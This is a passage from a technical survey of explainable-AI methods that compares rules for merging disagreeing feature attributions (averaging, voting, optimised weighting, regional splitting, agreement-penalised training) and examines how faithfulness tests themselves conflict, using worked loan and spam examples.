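Rieger and Hansen assume that a true explanation exists and that every method estimates it equally well. Averaging then cancels some of the errors, as it does with repeated measurements of a length. This assumption suits several runs of KernelSHAP with different random samples, but not explainers that measure different things. In the earlier example of a feature and its exact copy, marginal SHAP gave (1, 0) and conditional SHAP gave (0.5, 0.5). Their average, (0.75, 0.25), is the SHAP value for a masking rule that is marginal half the time and conditional the other half. This average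 doesn't help an auditor looking for direct use of a protected trait or one looking for proxies.

Rieger and Hansen's other rule, AGG-Var, divides each average by how much the explainers differ on that feature:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Var}} = \frac{\bar\phi_i}{\sigma_i + \epsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the explainers' attributions for feature $i$, and $\epsilon$ is a constant that prevents division by a number close to zero. In the loan example, the standard deviations are 0.18 for income, 0.19 for debt and 0.08 for savings. If $\epsilon$ is close to zero, the merged scores are about 2.0, 1.9 and 3.7, so savings ranks first, although no explainer ranked it first. Savings stays first for any $\epsilon$ below about 0.5. Rieger and Hansen set $\epsilon$ to ten times the mean standard deviation over their dataset. With a similar setting, about 1.5, income narrowly ranks first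 and savings ranks last.

Explanations can disagree because of something real in the model as well as because of error, but AGG-Var treats disagreement as a sign of error. In the earlier model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, the pure, partial and full effects of $x_1$ at one input were 0, −1.5 and −3. If $x_3$ averages zero and equals 1 at that input, its effect is exactly 1 on all three measures. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, AGG-Var gives −1.1 to $x_1$ and 10 to $x_3$, marking $x_1$ down only because it takes part in an interaction.

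Multiplying scores is stricter than averaging them, because a low score from one method sharply lowers the result. The best-known example is Guided Grad-CAM, introduced in the same paper as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's heat map is specific to one class but coarse. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, gives fine detail but distinguishes poorly between classes. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the coarse map to the size of the image and multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel. This assumes that each method supplies something the other lacks, so a pixel matters only if both highlight it.

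In the loan example, multiplying the scores gives 0.0225 for income, 0.027 for debt and 0.024 for savings. Debt ranks first because explainer C's score of 0.1 for income lowers that product despite the two high scores. Multiplication also requires unsigned scores, since two negative scores would produce a positive one.

Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues also tried taking the minimum or the maximum across methods. In this example, savings ranks first under the minimum and debt ranks first under the maximum. Roy and colleagues proposed a stricter rule for LIME and SHAP that keeps only features that are in both top-$k$ lists with the same sign. Applied to the top two features of all three explainers here, this rule would return nothing, because no feature is in every list.

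### Weighting the explainers

Averaging gives every explainer the same weight. The obvious refinement is to give better explainers more, which requires some measure of "better".

One measure is agreement with the other explainers. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, convert each explainer's attributions to ranks and give each explainer a confidence $c_j$, based on how well it matches each of the others. If $r_i^{(j)}$ is the rank explainer $j$ gives feature $i$, the merged rank is

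$$\bar r_i = \frac{\sum_j c_j\, r_i^{(j)}}{\sum_j c_j} .$$

The match between two explainers can be measured as the overlap between their top-$k$ lists. Pirie and colleagues prefer a measure based on neighbours. They find other inputs whose rankings are similar to the original input's under one explainer, then check whether they are also similar under the other.

Weighting explainers by how much they agree with each other assumes that the majority is more likely to be right. If overlap is measured using only the top feature, explainers A and B match each other and C matches neither, so C gets no weight. But explainers can match because they work in the same way. Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, so including both would raise the weight of each, whether or not they were accurate.

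*Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (Pirie, 2025) describes a later version of AGREE that weights explainers by robustness instead of agreement. It creates a series of altered inputs between the case being explained and another case of the same class that lies close to the other class. It then measures how similar each altered input is to the original input, and how similar its explanation is to the original explanation. The more closely these two similarities follow the same curve along the series, the more weight the explainer gets. Moving towards a real case produces more realistic inputs than adding random noise.

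Bobek and colleagues let the user choose and weight the quality measures. An explainer's ensemble score is the weighted sum of its quality scores, $ES_j = \sum_m w_m M_m^{(j)}$. The merged explanation is then

$$\phi^{\text{ens}} = \frac{\sum_j ES_j\,\gamma_j\,\phi^{(j)}}{\sum_j ES_j},$$

where $\gamma_j$ puts explainer $j$ on the common scale. They use three measures:

- *stability*: similar inputs get similar explanations
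- *consistency*: different accurate models get similar explanations for the same input
- *area under the loss curve*: how much accuracy falls as one disturbs the features, starting with those ranked least important (a small area is better, so the user has to reverse this measure before adding it to the others)

An explainer that returned the same attributions for every input and every model would score perfectly on stability and consistency but reveal nothing about the models. A correct explainer can also score poorly on consistency, since two accurate models may rely on different features. Bobek and colleagues acknowledge that combining stable explanations doesn't guarantee a stable result.

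Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2022), in *Truthful Meta-Explanations for Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, don't average at all. They choose one explainer's score for each feature:

1. Raise and lower each feature slightly and run the model each time.
2. Keep only the scores that pass a "truthfulness" test. A positive score passes if the prediction rises when the feature rises and falls when it falls. A negative score must show the reverse, and a score of zero must show almost no change.
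3. Sort the features by how much these changes moved the output on average.
4. Give the top feature its largest passing score, ignoring signs. Work down the list, choosing the largest passing score that does not exceed the one before. A feature with no passing score gets zero.

In the paper's example, three explainers give one feature scores of 0.5, 0.7 and −0.4. Only −0.4 passes the test, so the merged explanation uses it. The average would have been positive, at about 0.27.

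The procedure has the advantage of checking scores against the model instead of against each other. But it assumes that an attribution describes the effect of a small change. Mollas and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP does not guarantee this, but argue that users read it that way anyway. In the earlier job example, the test would reject SHAP's correct attribution of one point to the job and keep the gradient's attribution of zero, because a small change in the time does not change the score. Someone who wanted to know where the applicant's 1.5 points came from would get the wrong answer.

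Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues describe another approach, in which Zou and colleagues train a regression model to combine the explainers' heat maps. The model learns to predict the outlines that people have drawn around the relevant object in each image. This assumes that the classifier relies on the same parts of the image as people would. If the horse classifier relied on a source tag, the combined heat map would tend to highlight the horse and hide the classifier's reliance on the tag.

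### Finding the weights by optimisation

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, calculate new weights for every prediction. The weights $w_j$ cannot be negative and must sum to 1, and the merged explanation is $\phi^w = \sum_j w_j\phi^{(j)}$. To make it faithful, they choose the weights that minimise its infidelity:

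$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top\phi^w - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change to the input. The term $I^\top\phi^w$ is the drop in output that the attributions predict, and $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual drop. The default method adds a penalty for how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Both parts are quadratic in the weights, so a standard solver can find the best weights.

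Suppose that lowering one feature at a time by one unit reduces the loan applicant's score by 0.30 for income, 0.45 for debt and 0.25 for savings. The average of explainers A and C matches these drops exactly. With no penalty for instability, the solver assigns weights of one half to A, one half to C and zero to B, so debt ranks first.

With only three features, one could report the measured drops without using the explainers. The method is more useful for images. Decker and colleagues used 50 altered samples to set the weights for seven explainers, which is enough to determine seven weights but far too few to determine an attribution for every pixel.

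The result is another local approximation of the kind Han and colleagues described, limited to mixtures of existing explanations, so the choice of random changes matters as much as it does for a single explainer. For images, Decker and colleagues replaced random pixels with blurred ones.

A weighted average also cannot correct an error that all the methods share. For example, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline both give every black pixel a score of zero, so any weighted average of the two does too. Decker and colleagues therefore recommend a diverse set of methods. They also found that the weights varied from image to image, often across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Merged heat maps for two images may therefore measure different things, which makes them hard to compare.

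### Voting on ranks

Rankings have no units, so they avoid the problem of scale. Several voting rules can combine them, treating each explainer's ranking as a ballot.

The Borda count gives a feature one point for every feature ranked below it. In the loan example, income gets 2 points from explainer A, 2 from B and none from C, for a total of 4. Debt gets 3 and savings gets 2. Income wins, although it tied with debt when we averaged the attributions. Debt won under multiplication, and savings won under AGG-Var with a small constant. The three original explanations were the same each time, so only the choice of rule determined which feature the applicant would hear about first.

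Borda and averaging give different results here because explainer C gave debt a much higher attribution than income, 0.60 to 0.10. Averaging takes the size of that gap into account. Borda uses only the ranks and gives each step in rank the same weight, so it treats attributions of (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) much like (0.98, 0.02, 0).

The Kemeny–Young rule picks the order of features that reverses the fewest pairs across all the explainers' rankings. It assumes that each ranking is a noisy copy of one correct order. Trying every order is practical only for a few features, since ten features have 3,628,800 possible orders.

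Kemeny–Young and Borda can rank different features first. Suppose three explainers rank income first, debt second and age third, while two others rank debt first, age second and income third. Debt wins the Borda count with 7 points to income's 6, but Kemeny–Young puts income first because a majority of the explainers rank it above debt.

Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three explainers rank income first, then debt, then savings; two rank debt first, then savings, then income; and two rank savings first, then income, then debt. Income beats debt by 5 to 2, debt beats savings by 5 to 2, and savings beats income by 4 to 3. The Schulze method resolves this by also counting indirect wins, where a chain of wins is as strong as its smallest majority. Income beats savings through debt with a strength of 5, while savings beats income with a strength of 4, so the final order is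 income, debt, savings. The method assumes that larger majorities are more reliable.

Reciprocal rank fusion comes from document search, where it combines lists of results. With $r_i^{(j)}$ again the rank explainer $j$ gives feature $i$, the feature's score is

$$\sum_j \frac{1}{k + r_i^{(j)}},$$

where $k$ is a constant, usually 60. A small $k$ rewards first places heavily, and a large one makes the rule behave more like Borda. In the example with five explainers, debt wins if $k$ is 60, and income wins if it is 0.

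Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, combine voting with quality weights. They score LIME, SHAP and Anchors on complexity, faithfulness and stability, then turn the three scores into one weight with TOPSIS, a method for choosing among options with several criteria. TOPSIS imagines an ideal explainer with the best score on every criterion and a worst one with the lowest. If $S_j^+$ is explainer $j$'s distance from the ideal and $S_j^-$ its distance from the worst, its weight is

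$$w_j = \frac{S_j^-}{S_j^+ + S_j^-} .$$

Each feature's final score is the sum of $w_j / (r_i^{(j)})^2$ over the explainers. Squaring the rank makes first place worth four times as much as second.

The weights depend on which explainers are in the pool. If there are only two and one is better on every criterion, it gets a weight of 1 and the other gets 0, however small the difference. Chatterjee and colleagues also give the three criteria equal importance, because they had no basis for weighting them differently.

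### Rules and counterfactuals

Explanations of different types can't be averaged, because an attribution is a list of numbers, a rule describes a set of inputs, and a counterfactual is another input. For example, "income contributed 0.3" and "if the income rating is below 2, refuse" have no average.

One solution is to convert a rule into numbers. Bobek and colleagues give a feature 1 if it is in the Anchors rule and 0 if it isn't. Chatterjee and colleagues use the share of the data that fails the feature's condition. If the rule requires an income rating below 2 and 20% of applicants meet that condition, income gets an importance of 0.8. This assumes that restrictive conditions matter more. But the importance depends on the data as well as the model, so the same rule would give income a different importance at a bank with richer customers.

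Averaging also fails for two counterfactuals. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an income rating or a savings rating of at least 4, and an applicant has a 2 for both. One explainer's counterfactual raises income to 4, and another's raises savings to 4. Their average raises both to 3, and the lender would still refuse the loan.

Pirie describes two alternatives. EnsembleMCF ranks the counterfactuals from several explainers by how close they are to the original input, how few features they change, and how much they disagree with the others about the size or direction of the changes. GeneticMCF searches for a new counterfactual with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best. Running the model on the final counterfactual can confirm that it changes the prediction, regardless of how good the explainers' original counterfactuals were.

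It isn't clear that counterfactuals should agree, though. In the last example, both suggestions are correct, and an applicant who can't earn more needs the one about savings. Pirie recognises this conflict between agreement and diversity, and plans a search that balances the two. Bove and colleagues similarly suggest that incompatible explanations in general can be a useful source of diversity if they are faithful.

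Pirie proposes using a library of past cases to combine attributions with counterfactuals. For each new case, the system would look up similar ones and choose the attribution method that best matched the counterfactuals there. This would save the time needed to run every method. But because the method is chosen for its agreement with counterfactuals, that agreement could no longer count as independent support for the new counterfactual.

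### Dividing the inputs into regions

Some researchers reduce the conflict at its source instead of merging the results. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, give the example of a model that returns $x_0$ if $x_1$ is at least 0, and $x_2$ otherwise. All the features vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. They compare three global measures of importance:

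- *partial dependence*, which varies one feature while averaging the prediction over the others, and so captures pure effects
- SHAP, which captures partial effects
- *permutation importance*, which replaces one feature with random values and measures how much the output changes, and so captures full effects

Expressed as a mean squared effect, the importance of $x_1$ is 0 for partial dependence, 0.04 for SHAP and 0.17 for permutation importance. The feature only determines whether the model outputs $x_0$ or $x_2$, and the three measures treat this interaction differently. They agree if we explain the inputs with $x_1$ above 0 separately from those below 0, because the model is then $x_0$ in one region and $x_2$ in the other.

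Laberge and colleagues find such regions with a decision tree, which they call an FD-Tree. At each step, the algorithm tries different features and thresholds, and picks the split that leaves the model closest to additive within the two parts. (An additive model is a sum of separate functions of single features.) One way to measure this is the mean squared difference between the model and its additive part:

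$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x) - f_\emptyset - \sum_i f_i(x_i)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $f_\emptyset$ is the average prediction and $f_i$ is the pure effect of feature $i$. In the example, the tree split at $x_1 = 0.02$, very close to the correct value. The explainers then use only data from the same region for masking.

Inside each region, $x_1$ now has almost no importance because the tree already accounts for its role. The tree is therefore part of the explanation, and Laberge and colleagues recommend reporting it alongside the explanations for each region.

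GRANITE, from Herbinger and colleagues, extends the idea to conflicts caused by masking. The user chooses two explanations, $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$, and the algorithm looks for regions $\Omega$ with a low value of

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \Omega}\Big[\sum_i \ell\big(\phi_{1|\Omega}(i) - \phi_{2|\Omega}(i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\ell$ is the absolute or squared value. Each split must leave a minimum number of inputs on both sides, and the algorithm later undoes splits that reduce disagreement too little. In the model $3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$, splitting on $x_2$ removes the conflict over interactions. If $x_4$ depends on $x_3$, splitting on $x_3$ removes the conflict between marginal and conditional masking. Removing both conflicts takes four regions.

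Herbinger and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals. The effect of the hour on rentals peaked at rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days. With up to three levels of splits, disagreement over interactions fell to 4% of its original level, and disagreement between marginal and conditional effects fell to 11%.

Regions work best when effects change abruptly. For the model $x_1x_2$, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, two regions leave a quarter of the squared disagreement and four leave a sixteenth. The disagreement never reaches zero, and a user has to read one explanation per region. Herbinger and colleagues suggest grouping some features, such as hour and temperature in the bicycle model. Laberge and Ahmad (2026), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, prove that when an explainer scores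 groups of features, only interactions between groups cause disagreement. Larger groups therefore increase agreement but reveal less about each feature.

A regional explanation also has a narrower scope, because it compares an applicant only with others in the same region. As with a change of baseline, this can reverse the sign of a feature's attribution, so both explainers can agree within the region and still contradict their results for the whole dataset.

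Splitting the data into regions also doesn't resolve every conflict. In the job example, a split at one year would leave the score flat beyond that point, so SHAP and the gradient would both give the job zero there. But the model has no interactions, so an FD-Tree wouldn't make that split.

### Training the model for agreement

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), by Schwarzschild and colleagues, changes the model instead of the explanations. During training, a neural network normally adjusts its numbers to reduce its prediction error. Schwarzschild and colleagues add a penalty for disagreement between explainers, based on the correlation between their attributions. In outline, training minimises

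$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda\,(1 - \rho),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation and $\lambda$ sets how much agreement matters relative to accuracy. They argue that if explainers agree, the choice between them matters less to the people affected. They also acknowledge that agreement does not in itself make a model more interpretable.

Laberge and colleagues report that this penalty tends to make networks more linear. That fits their theory, since partial dependence, SHAP and permutation importance agree on any additive model if they use the same masking. If the network has become simpler, the agreement is genuine and the explanations are easier to interpret.

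However, the simpler model may make different decisions. In the first loan example, where the score was the lower of two ratings, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley approach disagreed about the applicant with 1 for income and 3 for savings. Suppose a penalty for disagreement pushed the model towards the average of the two ratings. Both methods would then give 0.5 to income and 1.5 to savings. But the applicant, whom the bank had refused, would now score 2 and get the loan, because the model would no longer require both income and savings. That would be a problem if the bank had a good reason for the requirement.

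Agreement after such training still describes the new model, but it is much weaker evidence that the explanations are right. A match between two explainers is normally informative because they could have differed, but here the training rewarded the match directly, and a flexible network might achieve it for those two explainers without becoming simpler in other ways. A better test is to apply an explainer not used in the training to new inputs and to measure the model's interactions directly. If the bank keeps using the old model, explanations of the retrained one have the same weakness as explanations of any other surrogate.

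## Does a merged explanation describe the model better than a single one?

A merged explanation usually scores better than the average of the methods it combines, but often no better than the best of them. Simple algebra explains much of this pattern. The scores are also open to dispute, because tests of faithfulness conflict, as explanation methods do.

### What averaging guarantees

Rieger and Hansen support averaging with a short proof. Suppose a prediction has a true explanation $\phi^*$, and $J$ explainers give attributions $\phi^{(1)}, \dots, \phi^{(J)}$ with mean $\bar\phi$. Each explainer's distance from the truth has two parts:

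$$\phi^{(j)} - \phi^* = (\phi^{(j)} - \bar\phi) + (\bar\phi - \phi^*).$$

Now square both sides and average over the explainers. The cross term contains the average of $\phi^{(j)} - \bar\phi$, which is zero because deviations from a mean cancel out. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|\phi^{(j)} - \phi^*\|^2 = \|\bar\phi - \phi^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|\phi^{(j)} - \bar\phi\|^2 .$$

The methods' average error equals the error of their mean explanation plus their spread. The spread is never negative, so the mean explanation's error is never larger than the average error, and the gap between the two grows as the methods disagree more.

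Suppose the true attribution is 0 and two methods give 1 and 3. Their squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. The mean of the two attributions is 2, which has a squared error of 4. The difference of 1 is the variance of the two attributions around their mean. Averaging the attributions therefore gives a lower squared error than the methods' average, but a higher one than the better method's. The mean is a sensible choice unless we know which method is better.

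Averaging two methods' explanations gives a more accurate result than the better method alone only if their errors partly cancel. If the errors are −2 and 3, the average has an error of 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25, compared with 4 and 9 for the separate methods. Across many predictions, suppose the two methods' errors average zero and are uncorrelated, with mean squared errors $e_1$ for the better method and $e_2$ for the other. The mean squared error of their average is then $(e_1 + e_2)/4$, so averaging improves on the better method only if $e_2$ is less than $3e_1$. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about $1.7e_1$.

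Averaging can't remove an error that all the methods share. Suppose every method overstates a feature's importance by 2, and each also has an independent error with a variance of 5. One method has an expected squared error of 4 + 5 = 9. Averaging ten methods reduces this to 4 + 0.5 = 4.5, and adding more methods can't bring it below 4.

The proof also doesn't require $\phi^*$ to be true. If we replace the true value of 0 with a false value of 10, the two methods that gave 1 and 3 have squared errors of 81 and 49, which average 65, while their mean has a squared error of 64. Averaging therefore brings us closer than the typical method to any explanation, including a wrong one. The guarantee comes from arithmetic, so it would hold even if the explainers had nothing to do with the model.

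It is also doubtful that a prediction has one true explanation. In the earlier example of a feature and its exact copy, marginal SHAP suits an auditor looking for direct use of a protected trait, and conditional SHAP suits one looking for proxies. Averaging the two gives either auditor a squared error of 0.125, half the methods' average error of 0.25, but the method that suits the auditor has no error.

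Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that an attribution doesn't specify how it should be read. A reader can take it as a forecast of how the score would change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the few that matter. It can be accurate under one reading and inaccurate under another.

Even if a true explanation exists, researchers rarely know it. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) points out that no oracle supplies true explanations for real models. Researchers therefore test most merged explanations indirectly, usually by altering the top-ranked features.

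### Results for averaged explanations

Rieger and Hansen tested their two merging rules, AGG-Mean and AGG-Var, on five image classifiers from the mid-2010s. The rules merged explanations from five methods: the gradient, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients. Rieger and Hansen divided each photograph into segments, replaced the segments with an uninformative fill in order of importance, and gave a higher score the earlier the network's output fell.

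| Network | Best single method | Its score | AGG-Mean | AGG-Var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | Grad-CAM | 77.8 | 81.1 | 81.2 |
| Xception | SmoothGrad | 75.0 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
| Inception | Grad-CAM | 78.7 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| VGG19 | Grad-CAM | 86.1 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| ResNet50 | Guided backpropagation | 80.9 | 80.9 | 81.0 |

The average, AGG-Mean, beat the best single method by 3.3 points on ResNet101 and tied with it on ResNet50. AGG-Var did slightly better than AGG-Mean, but Rieger and Hansen chose its constant after trying several values, so tuning may explain some of its small lead.

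The best single method varied by network. Guided backpropagation ranked first among the single methods on ResNet50 and last on Inception. Across all five networks, Grad-CAM had the highest average of the single methods, 78.9, while AGG-Mean averaged 81.0. A user who couldn't test each method on each network would therefore have gained about two points on average by using AGG-Mean instead of Grad-CAM.

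The advantage was smaller on simpler images. For networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), Rieger and Hansen removed random sets of pixels and checked whether the drop in output matched the total attribution of those pixels. The merged explanations did best on the clothing, but on the digits guided backpropagation did as well as AGG-Mean. Rieger and Hansen suggest that easier tasks have less uncertainty to average away. They also note that the test is less reliable for the digits, because turning a white pixel black adds information instead of just removing it.

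They also tested whether someone could manipulate the explanation. The attacker changes an image too slightly for people to notice, so that the network's output stays the same but the heat map resembles that of a different image. They attacked an average of three methods: the gradient, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network to the pixels. The attacker knew which methods were in the average.

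Over 100 images, the attack raised the correlation with the other image's heat map by 0.54 for the average and by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. It raised the overlap between the two maps' most important tenth of pixels by 0.24 for the average and by at least 0.40 for single methods. On a third measure, squared distance, the average was only slightly better than the plain gradient. Averaging made the attack less effective but didn't stop it. Resistance to manipulation also doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, since an explainer that returned the same heat map for every image would resist the attack perfectly.

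Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2024, with twelve explainers, a ResNet-18 network and five kinds of measure. The table compares three ways of merging the explanations with the average score of the twelve single methods. "Other class" measures how similar an explanation stays when the class being explained changes, so a low score is better.

| | Faithfulness (lower is better) | Other class (lower is better) | Robustness (lower is better) | Sparseness (higher is better) | Peak on the object (higher is better) |
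|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of single methods | 0.051 | 0.367 | 0.549 | 0.553 | 0.72 |
| Mean after standardising | 0.023 | 0.107 | 0.325 | 0.462 | 0.79 |
| Weighted by quality | 0.024 | 0.344 | 0.249 | 0.526 | 0.76 |
| Trained on human outlines | 0.102 | 0.735 | 0.227 | 0.395 | 0.81 |

The simple mean beat the average single method on every measure except sparseness, and a mean of many heat maps is bound to be less sparse. But on each measure, at least one single method beat all the merged ones. One would expect both results from the algebra. The best method differed between measures, so Hryniewska-Guzik and colleagues see reasonable performance on all of them as the main benefit of merging. They also warn that two attributions of equal size and opposite sign average to zero, which hides that both methods marked the feature as important.

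Merging the explanations with a regression model trained on human outlines gave a worse result. The merged explanation's highest point fell on the object about as often as with the other merging rules, but its faithfulness score was twice as bad as the average single method's. It also tended to highlight the centre of the image rather than the edges, whatever the image showed. This matches human outlines well when the objects are usually in the middle, but it reveals little about the network.

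For tabular data, Chatterjee and colleagues merged LIME, SHAP and Anchors on five datasets, with the modest aim of never getting the worst score. They compared the four explanations by average rank, where 1 is best. On the German Credit dataset, the merged explanation ranked 2.1 for faithfulness and 2.4 for stability, while SHAP alone ranked 2.0 and 1.0. Across all five datasets, SHAP's average faithfulness rank was also slightly better, at 2.2 against 2.3. The merged explanation did not meet its aim, because it tied with Anchors for the worst faithfulness on one credit dataset.

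The merged explanation did better on complexity, but that measure is computed only from the features' ranks, which always run from 1 to the number of features when there are no ties. Any two explanations without ties therefore get the same score, and the measure mostly reflects how many features are tied. The tests also covered only five or ten cases per dataset, and few of the differences in faithfulness were statistically significant.

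### Filtering the explainers before merging

In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations* (2026), Xu, Anguita and colleagues studied when merging helps and when it does harm. They tested ten explainers on two network architectures and four datasets (ImageNet and three medical ones). They divided each image into square patches and used each merging rule to pick the 20 most important.

They then masked those patches with the dataset's average colour. Their fidelity score is based on how well the network still classifies the images, and a lower score means that the chosen patches mattered more. Their consistency score is based on whether the predicted class changes, and lower is again better. These are the results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet:

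| Merging rule | Fidelity, unfiltered | Fidelity, filtered | Consistency, unfiltered | Consistency, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | – | 0.34 | – |
| Simple average | 0.37 | – | 0.45 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Schulze | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

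Without filtering, every way of merging was worse than the best single method on both measures. With filtering, all four voting rules beat the best single method on fidelity but were worse on consistency. Xu and colleagues write that merging suitable explanations consistently improves on the best single one, which is too strong for these results. The claim does fit their results for ResNet-18 on DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, where the filtered Borda count improved on the best single method's fidelity score (0.49 versus 0.52) and consistency score (0.55 versus 0.59).

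The filter works as follows. Voting rules of this kind have a theoretical justification if each explainer's ranking $\pi$ is a noisy copy of one correct ranking $\pi^*$, with a probability that falls exponentially with the distance between them:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp\big(-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)\big).$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two rankings, and a larger $\gamma$ means less noise. Nobody knows $\pi^*$, so Xu and colleagues use the merged ranking in its place:

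1. Take the top $n$ explanations and merge them.
2. For each image, measure the distance from each explanation to the merged one.
3. Use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions by the largest gap between their cumulative curves, to check whether the distances follow the exponential pattern.
4. Use the smallest $n$ that passes.

This procedure assumes that a correct ranking exists and that the merged ranking is close to it. The test only checks whether the explanations scatter around their consensus in the expected way, so a wrong consensus can pass. For example, if every explainer overrated the same patch, the consensus would overrate it too, and the distances could still look normal.

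Selecting the "top" explanations also requires some measure of quality. Dropping weak explainers could improve the merged result even if the noise model were irrelevant, as the limit of $3e_1$ in the earlier calculation suggests. To separate the two effects, one could compare the filtered Borda count with a simple average of the same $n$ explanations, or with a vote among $n$ good explanations that fail the test. The published table includes only comparisons of the filtered count with the best single method and with merging all the explanations.

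The voting rules also assume that the rankings are independent. Xu and colleagues trained separate networks on separate parts of the data, and found that merging their explanations worked about as well as when all the networks had the same data. They conclude that a lack of independence does little harm. But they varied the networks, and dependence is more worrying when explainers make the same mistake about the same network.

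### Tests of faithfulness also disagree

Whether a merged explanation beats the best single one can depend on the test, as Xu and colleagues' results show. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared three tests directly:

- *prediction gap*: add a little random noise to the top $k$ features and measure how much the prediction changes
- *ablation*: disturb the features in order of importance and measure how quickly the model's performance falls
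- *bottleneck distance*: measure how close a method's explanations are, as a set, to those of the other methods

The experiment began with an artificial dataset and a logistic regression, and took each feature's coefficient times its value as the true explanation. Swapping more and more of these explanations between inputs then made them steadily worse. A good test should give steadily worse scores as this happens, and ablation was the only test that did.

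Researchers ranked explanations from SHAP and Integrated Gradients with different baselines on four public datasets, using random numbers as a control. The tests showed little agreement about which explanations were most faithful. For a neural network that detected spam, the prediction gap with one kind of noise ranked random numbers above Integrated Gradients with a median baseline. The best baseline also depended on the number of features, $k$, with one baseline best for up to 11 features, another for 12 to 41, and a third for more than 41.

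The earlier spam filter shows how two reasonable tests can conflict. It adds 5 points if a message contains "winner" or "prize" or both, and 2 points if it contains "free", so a message with all three words scores 7. One explanation of that score names "winner" as the key word, and another names "free". *Sufficiency* measures how much the score drops if we keep only the named word, and a small drop is better. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much it drops if we delete the named word, and a large drop is better.

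| Named word | Score with only that word | Drop (sufficiency) | Score without that word | Drop (comprehensiveness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "winner" | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| "free" | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The sufficiency test favours "winner" because that word provides most of the score, and the comprehensiveness test favours "free" because it is the only word whose removal would lower the score, so neither test is faulty.

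Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two tests and a third, infidelity, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the others. They describe eight tests in terms of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They conclude that most disagreement between tests comes from these choices rather than measurement error, so it makes no sense to look for one correct test. The choice of test should depend on what people will use the explanation for.

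The failure of the prediction gap in Barr and colleagues' first experiment may support Shanklin and colleagues, although it looks like a counterexample because the true explanation was known. When small noise is added to a feature of a logistic regression, the change in output depends on the feature's coefficient, not its value. The "true" explanations were coefficients multiplied by values. A feature with a large coefficient and a value near zero would therefore rank high on the prediction gap and low in the true explanation, so the test was probably measuring something else. The gradient and gradient times input have the same difference in scale.

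The choices made in designing a test can also favour one method. Rawal and colleagues note that with a suitable way of altering the inputs, the prediction gap can reproduce SHAP or LIME exactly and so give that method a perfect score. The optimised weights of Decker and colleagues from the previous section raise a related problem. With no penalty for instability, the solver can always give one explainer all the weight, so the merged explanation can't have higher infidelity than the best single method on the samples used to set the weights. Lower infidelity is therefore informative only on new samples, and a better score on a different measure would be more convincing.

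Rawal and colleagues propose a test that avoids altered inputs. It finds the real cases most similar to the original case on only the features that an explanation ranks highest, then checks whether the model's predictions for them match its prediction for the original. This prevents a dishonest developer from fooling the test with a model that behaves differently on unrealistic inputs. But if one feature is an exact copy of another, matching on either one finds the same cases, so an explanation that includes the unused copy scores as well as one that includes the feature the model uses. The test is therefore better suited to predicting the model's output than to identifying which inputs the model uses.

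### Does agreement show that the explainers are right?

If the tests are disputed, agreement between explainers is another possible source of evidence, but its value depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two explainers each name the correct top feature out of ten 70% of the time, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the other nine features. They agree on the correct feature in 49% of cases and on a wrong one in 1% (0.3 × 0.3 ÷ 9), so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. If they always make the same errors, they always agree and are right only 70% of the time.

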